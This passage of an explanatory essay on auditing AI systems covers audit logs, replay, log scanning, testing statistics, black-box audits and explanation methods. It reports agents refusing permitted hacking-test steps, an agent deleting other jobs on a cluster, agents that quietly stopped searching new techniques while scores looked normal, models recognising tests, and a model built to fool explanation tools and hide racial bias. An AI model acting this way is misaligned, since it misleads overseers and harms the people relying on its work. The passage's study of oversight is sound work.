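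Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages, so reviewers received nothing. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted how long such mistakes tend to last and how many conversations they affect.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message sent on the platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers try to get round the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

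That is reassuring about the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web does not mention any check of a sample of the unflagged transcripts, which would be the natural way to estimate what Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other undiscovered problems of this kind.

An empty list of flags can mean that nobody misused the models or that no classifier was running. A company can tell these apart by logging every check, including those that find nothing. Had Anthropic done this, it would have had millions of exchanges with no matching checks, and a simple program that compared the totals could have raised the alarm within days. An unsigned blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), suggests making the logs independent of the switch that controls blocking and regularly sending harmful test messages through the system to see whether the classifier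 catches them.

Investigators have much less evidence when the raw record is missing too. In another incident from the same Risk Report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent deleted many other jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. According to the blog post, Anthropic could not determine exactly what the agent had intended because the logs were missing.

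### Running the decision again

An exact replay tests whether an entry is true. The lender runs version 4.2 on the figures in decision 48,213 and checks whether the output is again 0.8013. If it is, the log almost certainly has the right model, figures and output. If somebody had recorded 0.90 at the time, the replay would reveal the error, though the chain would not.

Replay is harder with a language model, partly because of sampling. Suppose a reply contains ten word choices that affect its meaning, and a new run without the original seed has a 90% chance of repeating each. The chance of repeating all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a replay would usually fail even if the log entry were perfectly accurate.

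Saving the seed helps, but the arithmetic can still differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Different chips may divide a long sum among their processors differently. Providers also process several customers' requests together to save time, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions.

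An error this small can change the decision of the lender's model only for an applicant almost exactly at the threshold. In a language model, it can change which of two almost equally likely words comes next. Every later word depends on that choice, so two runs that differ at one word may produce quite different replies.

Often the lender doesn't have the model. It sends text to a provider, which may update the model without changing the product's name or withdraw the old version. If the log records the exact version, investigators can at least tell when they are replaying a decision on a different model. To rerun the old version, the lender would need an agreement that the provider keeps it for some years.

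An agent's surroundings also change. The appeals policy may have been reworded by the time of the replay, so investigators have to give the model the saved text. They also have to give it the saved results of its tool calls and keep it from using the tools again, because a repeated call might send the applicant a second letter.

A successful replay is therefore strong evidence that an entry is accurate, while a failed one may mean very little. Kroll's claim that engineers can make any computer system reproducible is right in principle. They can save the seed, keep the version and run the additions in a fixed order, though this slows the system. But a lender that rents its model controls few of these things.

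Replay also requires access to the model, which the lender may not want to share. *Accountable Algorithms* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender would commit to its model and to the applicant's figures, then prove that the model outputs 0.8013 on those figures. The applicant could check the proof without seeing the model. However, a proof takes far more computation than the decision itself, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

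Kroll and his co-authors also consider decisions that deliberately use chance, such as the US lottery for immigrant visas. If officials could repeat the draw in private, they could publish whichever result they preferred. They therefore need to commit to a source of random numbers before the draw, so that others can repeat it and get the same winners.

### Searching a large log

An applicant who complains about a refusal has a reference number, which leads straight to one log entry. Other questions concern the whole log, such as how often the agent has given people the wrong deadline. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for answering such questions that draws on current practice. The paper is by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other organisations.

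In this method, researchers first decide what the analysis is for and put the logs into a database. They then read some of the logs and turn their broad question into something they can detect. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it fail because a tool was missing?", which they can answer by looking for the error message "command not found". Finally, they build automatic *scanners* to find such signs in the full set of logs, and analyse the results statistically.

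The running example is a test of AI agents on 40 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway, so a low score did not always mean that the agent lacked the skill.

To find out how often agents refused, researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed many others, because agents refused in many ways and newer models worded their refusals differently from older ones. Anyone relying on this search would have concluded that refusals were rare.

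Comparing a scanner's results with careful human reading shows how much the scanner misses. For example, a researcher might read 100 random transcripts and find ten refusals, of which the scanner caught three. If the scanner finds 60 refusals in the whole log, the true number is probably closer to 200, but this estimate is rough because the sample contains only ten refusals.

Language models make more flexible scanners than word lists, since they can recognise a refusal however the agent phrases it. Dubois and colleagues report that the models do well on some explicit signs, such as an agent writing that it is going to cheat, and less well on subtle ones. They recommend using the models with human checks.

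Their advice on which transcripts to read is useful because nobody can read everything. Each attempt in the hacking test could run to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than 100 hours to read. They suggest choosing some transcripts at random and deliberately adding others, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, failures at easy tasks, and cases close to the pass mark. If a rare kind of case matters a great deal, it should make up a larger share of what researchers read than it does of the log.

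Preparing the database can also remove useful records. In the example, the researchers removed incomplete runs, which makes sense for comparing scores, but someone looking for the cause of a crash would need those runs.

Reading can also reveal something that nobody thought to search for. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in a test called AgentHarm included the folder name "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

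Companies can easily neglect to read their records when the summary figures look good. In one Anthropic experiment, several Claude agents shared a notebook while they looked for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misbehave. According to the blog post on the Risk Report, one agent wrote in the notebook that it had decided to stop looking for new techniques and only improve existing ones, and others followed. The automatic scores stayed normal, and it took three days before someone noticed slow progress and read the notebook, which had been complete and accurate the whole time.

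### Privacy and storage

A log good enough to reconstruct a decision contains the information that people most want to keep private. The lender's log has incomes, debts and letters about personal troubles, all in one place. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection. The lender can reduce the harm from a leak by using reference numbers instead of names, limiting who can read the entries and recording who reads them.

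Hash chains also make deletion difficult, because removing a record breaks the chain. Data protection law may require the lender to delete an applicant's details after some years. The lender can do this without breaking the chain if it puts only a commitment to the details, H(details, s), in the chain and stores the details and the random number s elsewhere. When it deletes both, the commitment stays, so the chain still verifies. The commitment no longer reveals anything about the applicant, but nobody can replay the decision on her application either.

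Storage is cheap for the lender's model. If an entry takes one kilobyte, a million decisions take one gigabyte. An agent's run might involve 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes of text, so a million runs would take 200 gigabytes, which is still affordable. The total can grow much faster if the software saves the entire conversation again at each step. A run of 100 steps that each add two kilobytes would then take about ten megabytes instead of 200 kilobytes.

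Activations take up a lot of storage. For a model with 80 layers that each produce 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, they come to 1.28 megabytes per token, or 64 gigabytes for a run of 50,000 tokens. It is far cheaper to keep the model and the inputs and recompute the activations when somebody needs them, which is another reason to make exact replay possible.

The hardest choice is how long to keep the text. Shorter periods protect people's privacy, but a fault may stay hidden until after the relevant records are deleted. If Anthropic had deleted its contractor transcripts after three months, it could not have searched those from most of the eleven months in which its classifiers were off.

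### What a sound trail proves

If the lender has done all this, it can prove the following about the refusal and the agent's reply:

- The lender recorded these figures, this output and this decision, and nobody has altered the entry since the regulator received the hash that covers it.
- Version 4.2 is the same file that the risk committee approved, and the lender committed to it before this application arrived.
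- Version 4.2 outputs 0.8013 on the recorded figures, if the replay succeeds.
- The rule in force that day required a refusal at 0.8013.
- The agent received the appeals policy in the recorded wording and its tools returned the recorded results, provided that software outside the agent's control made the record.
- Someone using officer 27's account approved the reply without editing it, although this doesn't prove that the officer read it.
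- The log contains every refusal, if its total matches a count that the lender's own system did not produce.

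## Testing a system by its inputs and outputs

A sound audit trail can prove what the lender's model did with one application. To find out whether the model approves some groups less often than others, or how often the lender's agent tells people the wrong deadline, a regulator needs many cases. She can analyse decisions the lender has already logged, which involve real applicants, but she can't change the inputs. She can also send the system her own inputs and change one detail at a time, though she then has to guess what real applicants will send. Neither kind of test requires access to the model's weights.

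### Comparing approval rates in the log

Suppose the lender approved 3,000 of the 5,000 group A applicants in the log and 2,250 of the 5,000 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points.

Some gap would probably appear by chance even if the groups had the same prospects. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of applicants to another:

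√(0.60 × 0.40 / 5,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0099

The standard error is about one point. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 1.9 points, so the underlying gap is probably between 13.1 and 16.9 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the observed gap.

This is enough for a regulator who wants to regulate results, as Pasquale proposed. But it does not show what causes the gap, because two very different lenders could have exactly these approval rates:

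| | Lender X, group A | Lender X, group B | Lender Y, group A | Lender Y, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with low debt | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate with low debt | 80% | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Approval rate with high debt | 30% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Overall approval rate | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |

Lender X treats people with similar debts alike, and its gap exists because more people in group B have high debt. Lender Y approves group B less often at both levels of debt. The log records debts, so the regulator can tell these lenders apart. But she also has to allow for income and everything else the model received, which leaves few similar applicants to compare. If she sorts 10,000 people into 20 bands of debt and 20 of income, the average cell has 25 people. She also needs to know each applicant's group, which the entry for decision 48,213 does not include.

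Lender X may be treating applicants unfairly too. Whether high debt is a fair reason to refuse people depends partly on whether it predicts missed payments as well in group B as in group A. The log can't show this for refused applicants, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. For the same reason, the regulator cannot directly apply *equal opportunity* to this log, since that common standard of fairness compares approval rates only among people who would repay.

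The size of the gap also depends on whether the auditor measures it as a difference or a ratio. A lender that approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B has the same 15-point difference as one that approves 20% and 5%. But group B's approval rate is three quarters of group A's at the first lender and one quarter at the second. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, treat the choice of measure as a normative question.

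The gap also depends on who applies. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines a disparity as the difference between two groups' average outputs over a particular population. If next year's applicants from group B have the same debts as those from group A, lender X's gap will disappear without any change to its model.

### Changing one detail at a time

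The regulator can look for a cause by experimenting on the model. Suppose it receives postcodes, and she suspects it uses them as a stand-in for group. She takes the 5,000 applications from group B, gives each a postcode typical of group A, changes nothing else and runs them again. If the approval rate rises from 45% to 55%, the model's use of postcodes explains much of the gap. She could not learn this as reliably from the log, because real applicants from different postcodes differ in many other ways.

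These experiments only test suspicions somebody already has. They can also produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone paying a very low rent in an expensive area, and the model's output for them may not be a good guide to how it treats real people.

Owners may also object to unlimited queries, because someone who sends enough of them can train a copy of the model, and the lender regards its model as a trade secret. Ajarra and Basu therefore propose that the auditor learn only how the model compares people from different groups. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate the disparity accurately even though several different models were consistent with the answers.

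### What a clean test rules out

Approval decisions are common, so a few thousand are enough to measure them well. Failures are often rare. Suppose the regulator sends the lender's agent 3,000 letters and finds no wrong deadline in the replies. If each reply independently has a probability p of containing one, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

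(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such sets of 3,000 tests would include at least one failure. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 wrong deadlines in 10 million letters, and the tests cannot distinguish that rate from zero.

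Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to published safety tests, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. If none of 520 prompts produces harmful output, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur defends such tests against critics who think them nearly worthless, since 299 clean tests rule out a harm rate of 1%. Rarer harms require proportionally more tests, and ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

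Suppose the agent gives a wrong deadline only when a letter mentions a particular closed branch, and one letter in a million does. The chance of seeing this failure in 3,000 tests is 1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The regulator would almost certainly miss it, yet about ten people in every 10 million would get the wrong deadline. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, she would need about three million tests. At one minute per reply, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them.

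The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 letters come from 300 templates with ten variants each. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the regulator has effectively run only 300 tests, and her limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation between variants is 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur uses gives 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1,580 effective tests, and a limit of roughly 0.19%.

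Evaluators can learn more from a test that finds no failures by measuring how close the system came to failing. A language model may answer a dangerous question safely once and still have a one in 10,000 chance of answering it harmfully. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each query. They found that the highest chances in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures at up to 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. This improves on counting failures, but evaluators have to know which behaviour they are looking for.

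Testers can also estimate how often failures of an unknown type will occur, using a method from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of animals belong to species that nobody has recorded yet. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 3,000 tests reveal six types of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%.

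Testers tend to check the estimated rate of new types of failure repeatedly and stop when it is low enough, which makes an ordinary margin of error too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit on this rate that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. A developer who stops at 0.2% still does not know how severe the new failures will be.

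### Whether the test inputs resemble real ones

All these limits concern inputs like the ones in the test. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean test places no limit at all on failures in use. If all 3,000 test letters are in English, and the agent gets deadlines wrong whenever someone writes in Welsh, the regulator's 0.1% has nothing to do with Welsh speakers. Kaur also compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. (They may be closer to what attackers send, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.)

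Test inputs can also be too similar to the training data. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. The networks were meant to send a request to a physicist if the request broke any of four rules. A request breaks the jaw rule, for example, if it sets a limit on the dose to the jaw that the plan cannot meet. In the training data for some networks, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke another rule, so these networks never learned the jaw rule. They caught every request that broke one of the other dose rules, but none that broke only the jaw rule. A hospital that tested them on cases like the training data would not have found this fault.

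The researchers had written the rules as a program, so they could also compare each network with the program on about 400,000 requests spread over the whole range of inputs. The comparison took under a second and separated every flawed network from the healthy ones. Few systems have such a program to compare with, because a lender that could write down exactly which applicants should get a loan wouldn't need a neural network.

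A system can also be tested on real inputs. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message and lets a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions made this way with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For categories of disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test that uses prompts selected because they had caused trouble before.

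Outside testers rarely have a system's own conversations with users, but they can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) predicted failure rates from about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within about three times the real rates, which is surprisingly good for old data from a different group of users. They were much worse for failures connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, where the errors were about 37 times as large. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and an agent's failures often depend on tools and long tasks.

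### Planted flaws in 32 clinical models

Skilled testers follow up odd answers instead of sending thousands of unrelated inputs. Because each message depends on the last, Kaur counts the whole effort as a single trial. One such trial can still be strong evidence. If a tester would find a problem 90% of the time in a flawed system and wrongly report one 10% of the time in a sound system, a clean result divides the odds that the system is flawed by nine. But somebody has to measure the 90% detection rate, and the natural way is to give the tester systems with known flaws.

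In November 2026, Liu and Yang of Tianjin Medical University tested models this way in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. The models use 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. They include neural networks, tree-based models and simpler formulas.

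The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave 24 flawed and eight clean ones. They expressed the flaws in log-odds, a scale on which subtracting one unit turns a risk of 50% into 27%. There were three kinds of flaw:

- *A subgroup with too low a risk.* One model subtracted a unit for women with a severe type of stroke.
- *A reversed risk factor.* One model treated drowsiness as a good sign.
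- *An implausible step.* One model added a unit of risk to everyone over 69.

The tester was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code to get a model's predictions for invented patients, but it could not see the weights and did not know which models had flaws. It tested each model three times, and a program judged its reports by rules the researchers had set beforehand.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, where the researchers had reversed the weakest risk factor. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 models, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. A run usually took about 15 minutes.

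Its other reports were much less useful. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed, though the researchers had expected no more than 10% to fail. Most of the failures described something real but too small to pass, such as a slight step in risk at a certain blood pressure. For 15% of the checkable reports, the researchers could not find the reported problem at all. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. A hospital could not conclude from the length of such a list that the model was unsafe, though on flawed models the planted flaw nearly always came first.

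The researchers also wrote an ordinary program to search for flaws using queries. It found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, though Astra's instructions also described the three kinds. The study therefore shows that queries are enough to find large flaws of an expected kind in models like these, but it doesn't show how many flaws of an unexpected kind a tester would find.

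Queries also can't show whether the patterns in a model are true of patients; that requires checking them against patient data. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the clean models. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Whether seeing the weights helped

For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also ran the test with the weights available. Astra wrote a simplified formula for each model, and the researchers measured how well it reproduced the model's predictions, with 1 as a perfect match. The formulas scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

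Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), tested this more thoroughly on networks of up to 38,401 weights trained on simulated patients. In all 39 runs, 12 of which used queries alone, Astra recovered the relationship that the researchers had planted. For another network, the training data under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. When Astra could read the weights but not run calculations, it became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

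Reading the weights was also slower in the radiotherapy study. Nusrat and Nusrat let another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, send each network at most 150 requests. It found a missing rule or a shifted dose threshold in two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights took up to tens of minutes. A hidden trigger made some networks approve faulty requests when the tumour region measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Each method found it in only one of three networks.

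Repairing a network required its weights, but for finding flaws in these small models, the weights added almost nothing to what experiments could show. An auditor of the lender's model therefore has good reason to start with queries, particularly if the lender refuses to share the weights.

### From 25 inputs to a 100-token prompt

These models are much easier to test than a language model because they have few inputs. Of the 25 facts in the stroke study, 21 are yes-or-no answers, which can combine in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways. A computer could try them all quickly, but Astra did not need to, because each planted flaw depended on at most three facts, and there are only 2,300 ways to choose three facts out of 25. The rarest flaw affected about 1% of patients.

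A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2 XL's, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A tester who had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, and a model usually responds in similar ways to similar prompts. Sampling therefore works well for finding common failures, but badly for finding one that depends on a phrase nobody thinks to try. A tester could vary every input to the stroke models systematically, which would expose any flaw. With a language model, she has to guess which variations matter, and a method that shows which inputs the network treats specially could help her choose. This is the strongest reason to expect that understanding a large model's internals would help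 in finding flaws, even though it hardly helped with small models.

### Checking a test that the owner ran

Large tests are expensive. The lender can afford them more easily than its auditor, but it has a motive to report a good result. In September 2026, Couteau and colleagues published protocols that let a system's owner do most of the work while the auditor checks a small part of it. They are *interactive proofs*, in which a party with few resources questions a more powerful one it does not trust.

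Suppose the lender claims that 5% of its agent's replies contain an error. The auditor decides to accept the claim if it is within one point of the truth and to reject it if it is off by more than two. The difference between these two tolerances, g, is 0.01. Measuring a rate with an error of about g takes on the order of 1/g² cases, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With g = 0.01, that is about 10,000 cases. The simplest protocol works like this:

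1. The lender fixes its agent, a program that generates test letters, and the rules for marking replies.
2. A public lottery draw held afterwards supplies the random numbers from which the program generates 10,000 letters, so the lender cannot choose easy ones.
3. The lender runs the agent on all the letters, marks every reply as right or wrong, and sends the auditor the marks.
4. The auditor checks that about 5% of the marks are "wrong". She then picks some letters at random, runs the agent on them with the same settings, marks the replies herself and rejects the claim if any mark differs.

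Suppose 600 of the 10,000 replies are wrong and the lender wants to report 500. It has to mark at least 100 wrong replies as right, which is 1% of the total. The chance that the auditor misses all the mislabeled replies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, if she checks 100 random replies, and 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, if she checks 300. This matches the 3/n rule. If g is the gap between the true and reported error rates, here 1%, she needs to check about 3/g replies for 95% confidence.

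The auditor saves more work as the required precision increases. At g = 0.001, the lender would evaluate about a million letters and the auditor a few thousand. Other auditors could check the same marks, so the lender would need to run the large test only once. The lender must send its marks before it learns which letters the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could falsify only the marks that won't be checked.

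Generated letters make testing easier, but the results then apply only to generated letters. Couteau and colleagues warn that claims about small groups are especially sensitive to differences between generated and real people. Suppose a model approves 450 of the 1,000 members of group B in a generated population of 10,000 loan applicants. If the real population is the same except that 200 of the refused members of group B are replaced by people the model would approve, the group's real approval rate is 65%, not 45%, even though the two populations differ by only 2%.

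The auditor can use real cases instead, but then she has to collect about 10,000 of them herself, although she would still evaluate only a few hundred. Couteau and colleagues proved that no protocol of this kind can generally avoid collecting that many. Marking can also be a problem, because two people judging whether a reply contains an error will sometimes honestly disagree. The protocols can allow for this only if the average disagreement is less than half of g, which at g = 0.01 means fewer than one case in 200. That seems achievable for a wrong deadline, but probably not for a judgment such as whether a reply was helpful.

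### When the tested system is not the one in use

All of this is evidence only about the system that answered the auditor's queries. The lender could give her a fairer model than the one it uses, or change some of the answers. Ajarra and Basu designed a version of their audit for an owner who changes answers whenever the estimated disparity looks bad. It works if the chance of a false answer is always less than one half, but no analysis of the answers alone can help if the owner can falsify all of them.

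A system can also behave differently in use than in testing without any dishonesty. The provider may update the model, and results from the old version do not apply to the new one. In the radiotherapy study, Claude repaired flawed networks by changing a few of their weights, sometimes to enormous values. The repaired networks passed their tests, but when the researchers ran them in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise format often used for speed, several sent every request straight to automated planning, including those a physicist should have seen.

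An agent's behaviour also depends on its environment. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", or using web search as a calculator, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the test and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Some language models also recognise tests and behave differently during them.

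The lender's log can help with the simplest of these problems. The auditor picks 300 logged decisions at random and runs the original application forms through the system she tested. If all 300 outputs match the log, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of logged decisions that the tested system would not reproduce. Using the original forms, rather than the figures the model received, also tests the software that converts monthly incomes to yearly ones.

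Replaying logged inputs doesn't work as a check on the lender's agent, because a language model's replies often don't match the log even when nothing is wrong. The auditor can instead mark a random sample of logged replies and compare their error rate with the rate in her test. Similar rates would not prove that the systems are the same, but a large difference would show that her test had missed something important about how the lender uses the agent.

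## Finding the reasons for a single decision

The refused applicant wants to know why the lender's model refused her, and probably cares little about how it treats other people. The entry for decision 48,213 has her income, her debt and the output of 0.8013, but doesn't show how the model got from those inputs to that output. The lender could add a "reasons" field and have software fill it in with a post-hoc explanation of the loan model's decision. For the agent that answers letters, the field could hold the model's written reasoning.

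Whether either of these counts as a reason depends on its *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what produced the output. A believable explanation can be unfaithful. For example, the lender could write "high debt" beside every refusal, whatever the real cause, and most applicants would accept it.

### Dividing the 0.80 between income and debt

Suppose an engineer runs version 4.2 on the applicant's real figures and then on three altered applications, in which she replaces the low income, the high debt or both with normal figures. The refusal probabilities are:

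| | Normal debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Low income | 0.20 | 0.80 |

She needs the model for this because the log contains only the score of 0.80. With only a low income or only a high debt, the applicant would have scored below the 0.5 threshold and received her loan.

Many post-hoc methods divide the difference between 0.10 and 0.80 among the inputs. The best known uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017) adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method starts from the normal applicant, switches the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's figures, and notes how much each switch adds. The order matters, so it averages over all the orders:

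| Order | Low income adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The two values always add up to the whole difference, here 0.70. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest take normal ones. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

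The values "debt 0.40, income 0.30" leave out the most important fact about the refusal. If the two effects simply added up, the output would be 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40, and the applicant would have her loan. The other 0.40 appears only when low income and high debt occur together. Shapley's method splits this *interaction* equally, adding 0.20 to each input's value, so you can't tell from the two values that there was an interaction.

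A second lender's model gives the same 0.10 for a normal applicant and 0.80 for this one, but 0.55 for low income alone and 0.65 for high debt alone. Its Shapley values are also 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt. Yet if this applicant paid off her debt, the first lender would now give her a loan and the second would still refuse.

### Two true explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) proposed these explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because organisations can give them without disclosing how the model works. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant either of these:

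- With a normal debt, your refusal probability would have been 0.20, and we would have approved you.
- With a normal income, your refusal probability would have been 0.30, and we would have approved you.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who would have been approved with either less debt or a higher income. If she is told only about the debt, she will probably conclude that her income was fine. If she is told only about her income, she may look for a better job when paying off a loan would have been easier. Neither explanation describes how debt and income interact. If she got both, she could work out that the refusal required both conditions, though not how strongly they combined.

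The more inputs a model has, the more true explanations the lender can choose from. With 25 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2,625 ways to change up to three of them, and many of those might reverse a refusal. A lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can pick a counterfactual about savings. Laws that entitle people to an explanation without specifying which one therefore leave much of that choice to the lender.

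Anyone with the model can check a counterfactual. An auditor runs version 4.2 with the normal debt and sees whether the output is 0.20. But the result applies only to version 4.2. If the applicant spends a year paying off her debt and the lender has moved to version 5 by then, she may be refused again.

### Why explanations of the same refusal disagree

Both methods depend on what "normal" means. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with typical people in her town, who also have low incomes but normal debts. The starting point is now 0.20, her income is no longer unusual, and her debt accounts for the whole difference of 0.60. Each division is correct for its own comparison, and the lender has to choose which comparison to use.

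Random sampling causes other disagreements. For a model with 25 inputs, an exact Shapley calculation needs the output for 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of orders. Suppose that, for the two-input model, the software draws ten orders at random and income comes first in only three. The estimate for income is then 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.38, and for debt it is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.32, which wrongly puts income ahead of debt. Income comes first three times or fewer in about 17% of such samples. Sampling more orders solves this problem, but a lender that runs the software only once will not know whether its estimate is affected.

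Another popular method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on random variations of the application. Its result depends on which variations it uses. Income seems to matter a lot (0.50) if most of them keep the high debt, but only a little (0.10) if most have normal debt. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola (2018) found in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that tiny changes to an input can greatly change its explanation while the model's output barely moves. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Most had seen methods give conflicting explanations in their own work, and they tended to settle the conflict by rules of thumb.

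A dishonest owner can exploit these weaknesses. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a model that discriminated by race on real cases. Explanation software queries a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. Their model detected the artificial cases and handled them without regard to race, so the explanations often pointed to harmless inputs. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method.

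The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns organisations that such tools will not give them a full picture of an opaque model, and expects them to pass that warning on to the people they make decisions about. It also recommends combining several kinds of explanation, including measures of interaction and counterfactuals. For a model with two inputs, the lender can record all four probabilities, from which anyone could derive the Shapley values, the counterfactuals and the interaction. With 25 inputs, the lender has to choose what to record. The entry should include the comparison, the random seed and the software version, so that a reviewer can recompute the explanation and try a different comparison.

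Even the four probabilities only describe the model's behaviour near one application. This applicant owes £21,000 and earns £19,200 a year, so the model may have learned to compare debt with income. Or it may have learned to treat high debt and low income as a warning only when they occur together. Both rules would fit the table, but they would give different results for someone who earns £60,000 and owes £65,000. The engineer could run that application too, but only if she had thought of both possibilities. For credit decisions, the ICO points lenders towards transparent models, whose rules anyone can read directly.

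### Why written reasoning can be part of the computation

Shapley values are hard to apply to the lender's agent, because its input is a whole letter and its output is another letter. But many language models write out their working before they answer, which looks more like a reason than a Shapley value does. The log of run 7,304 has a field for this working.

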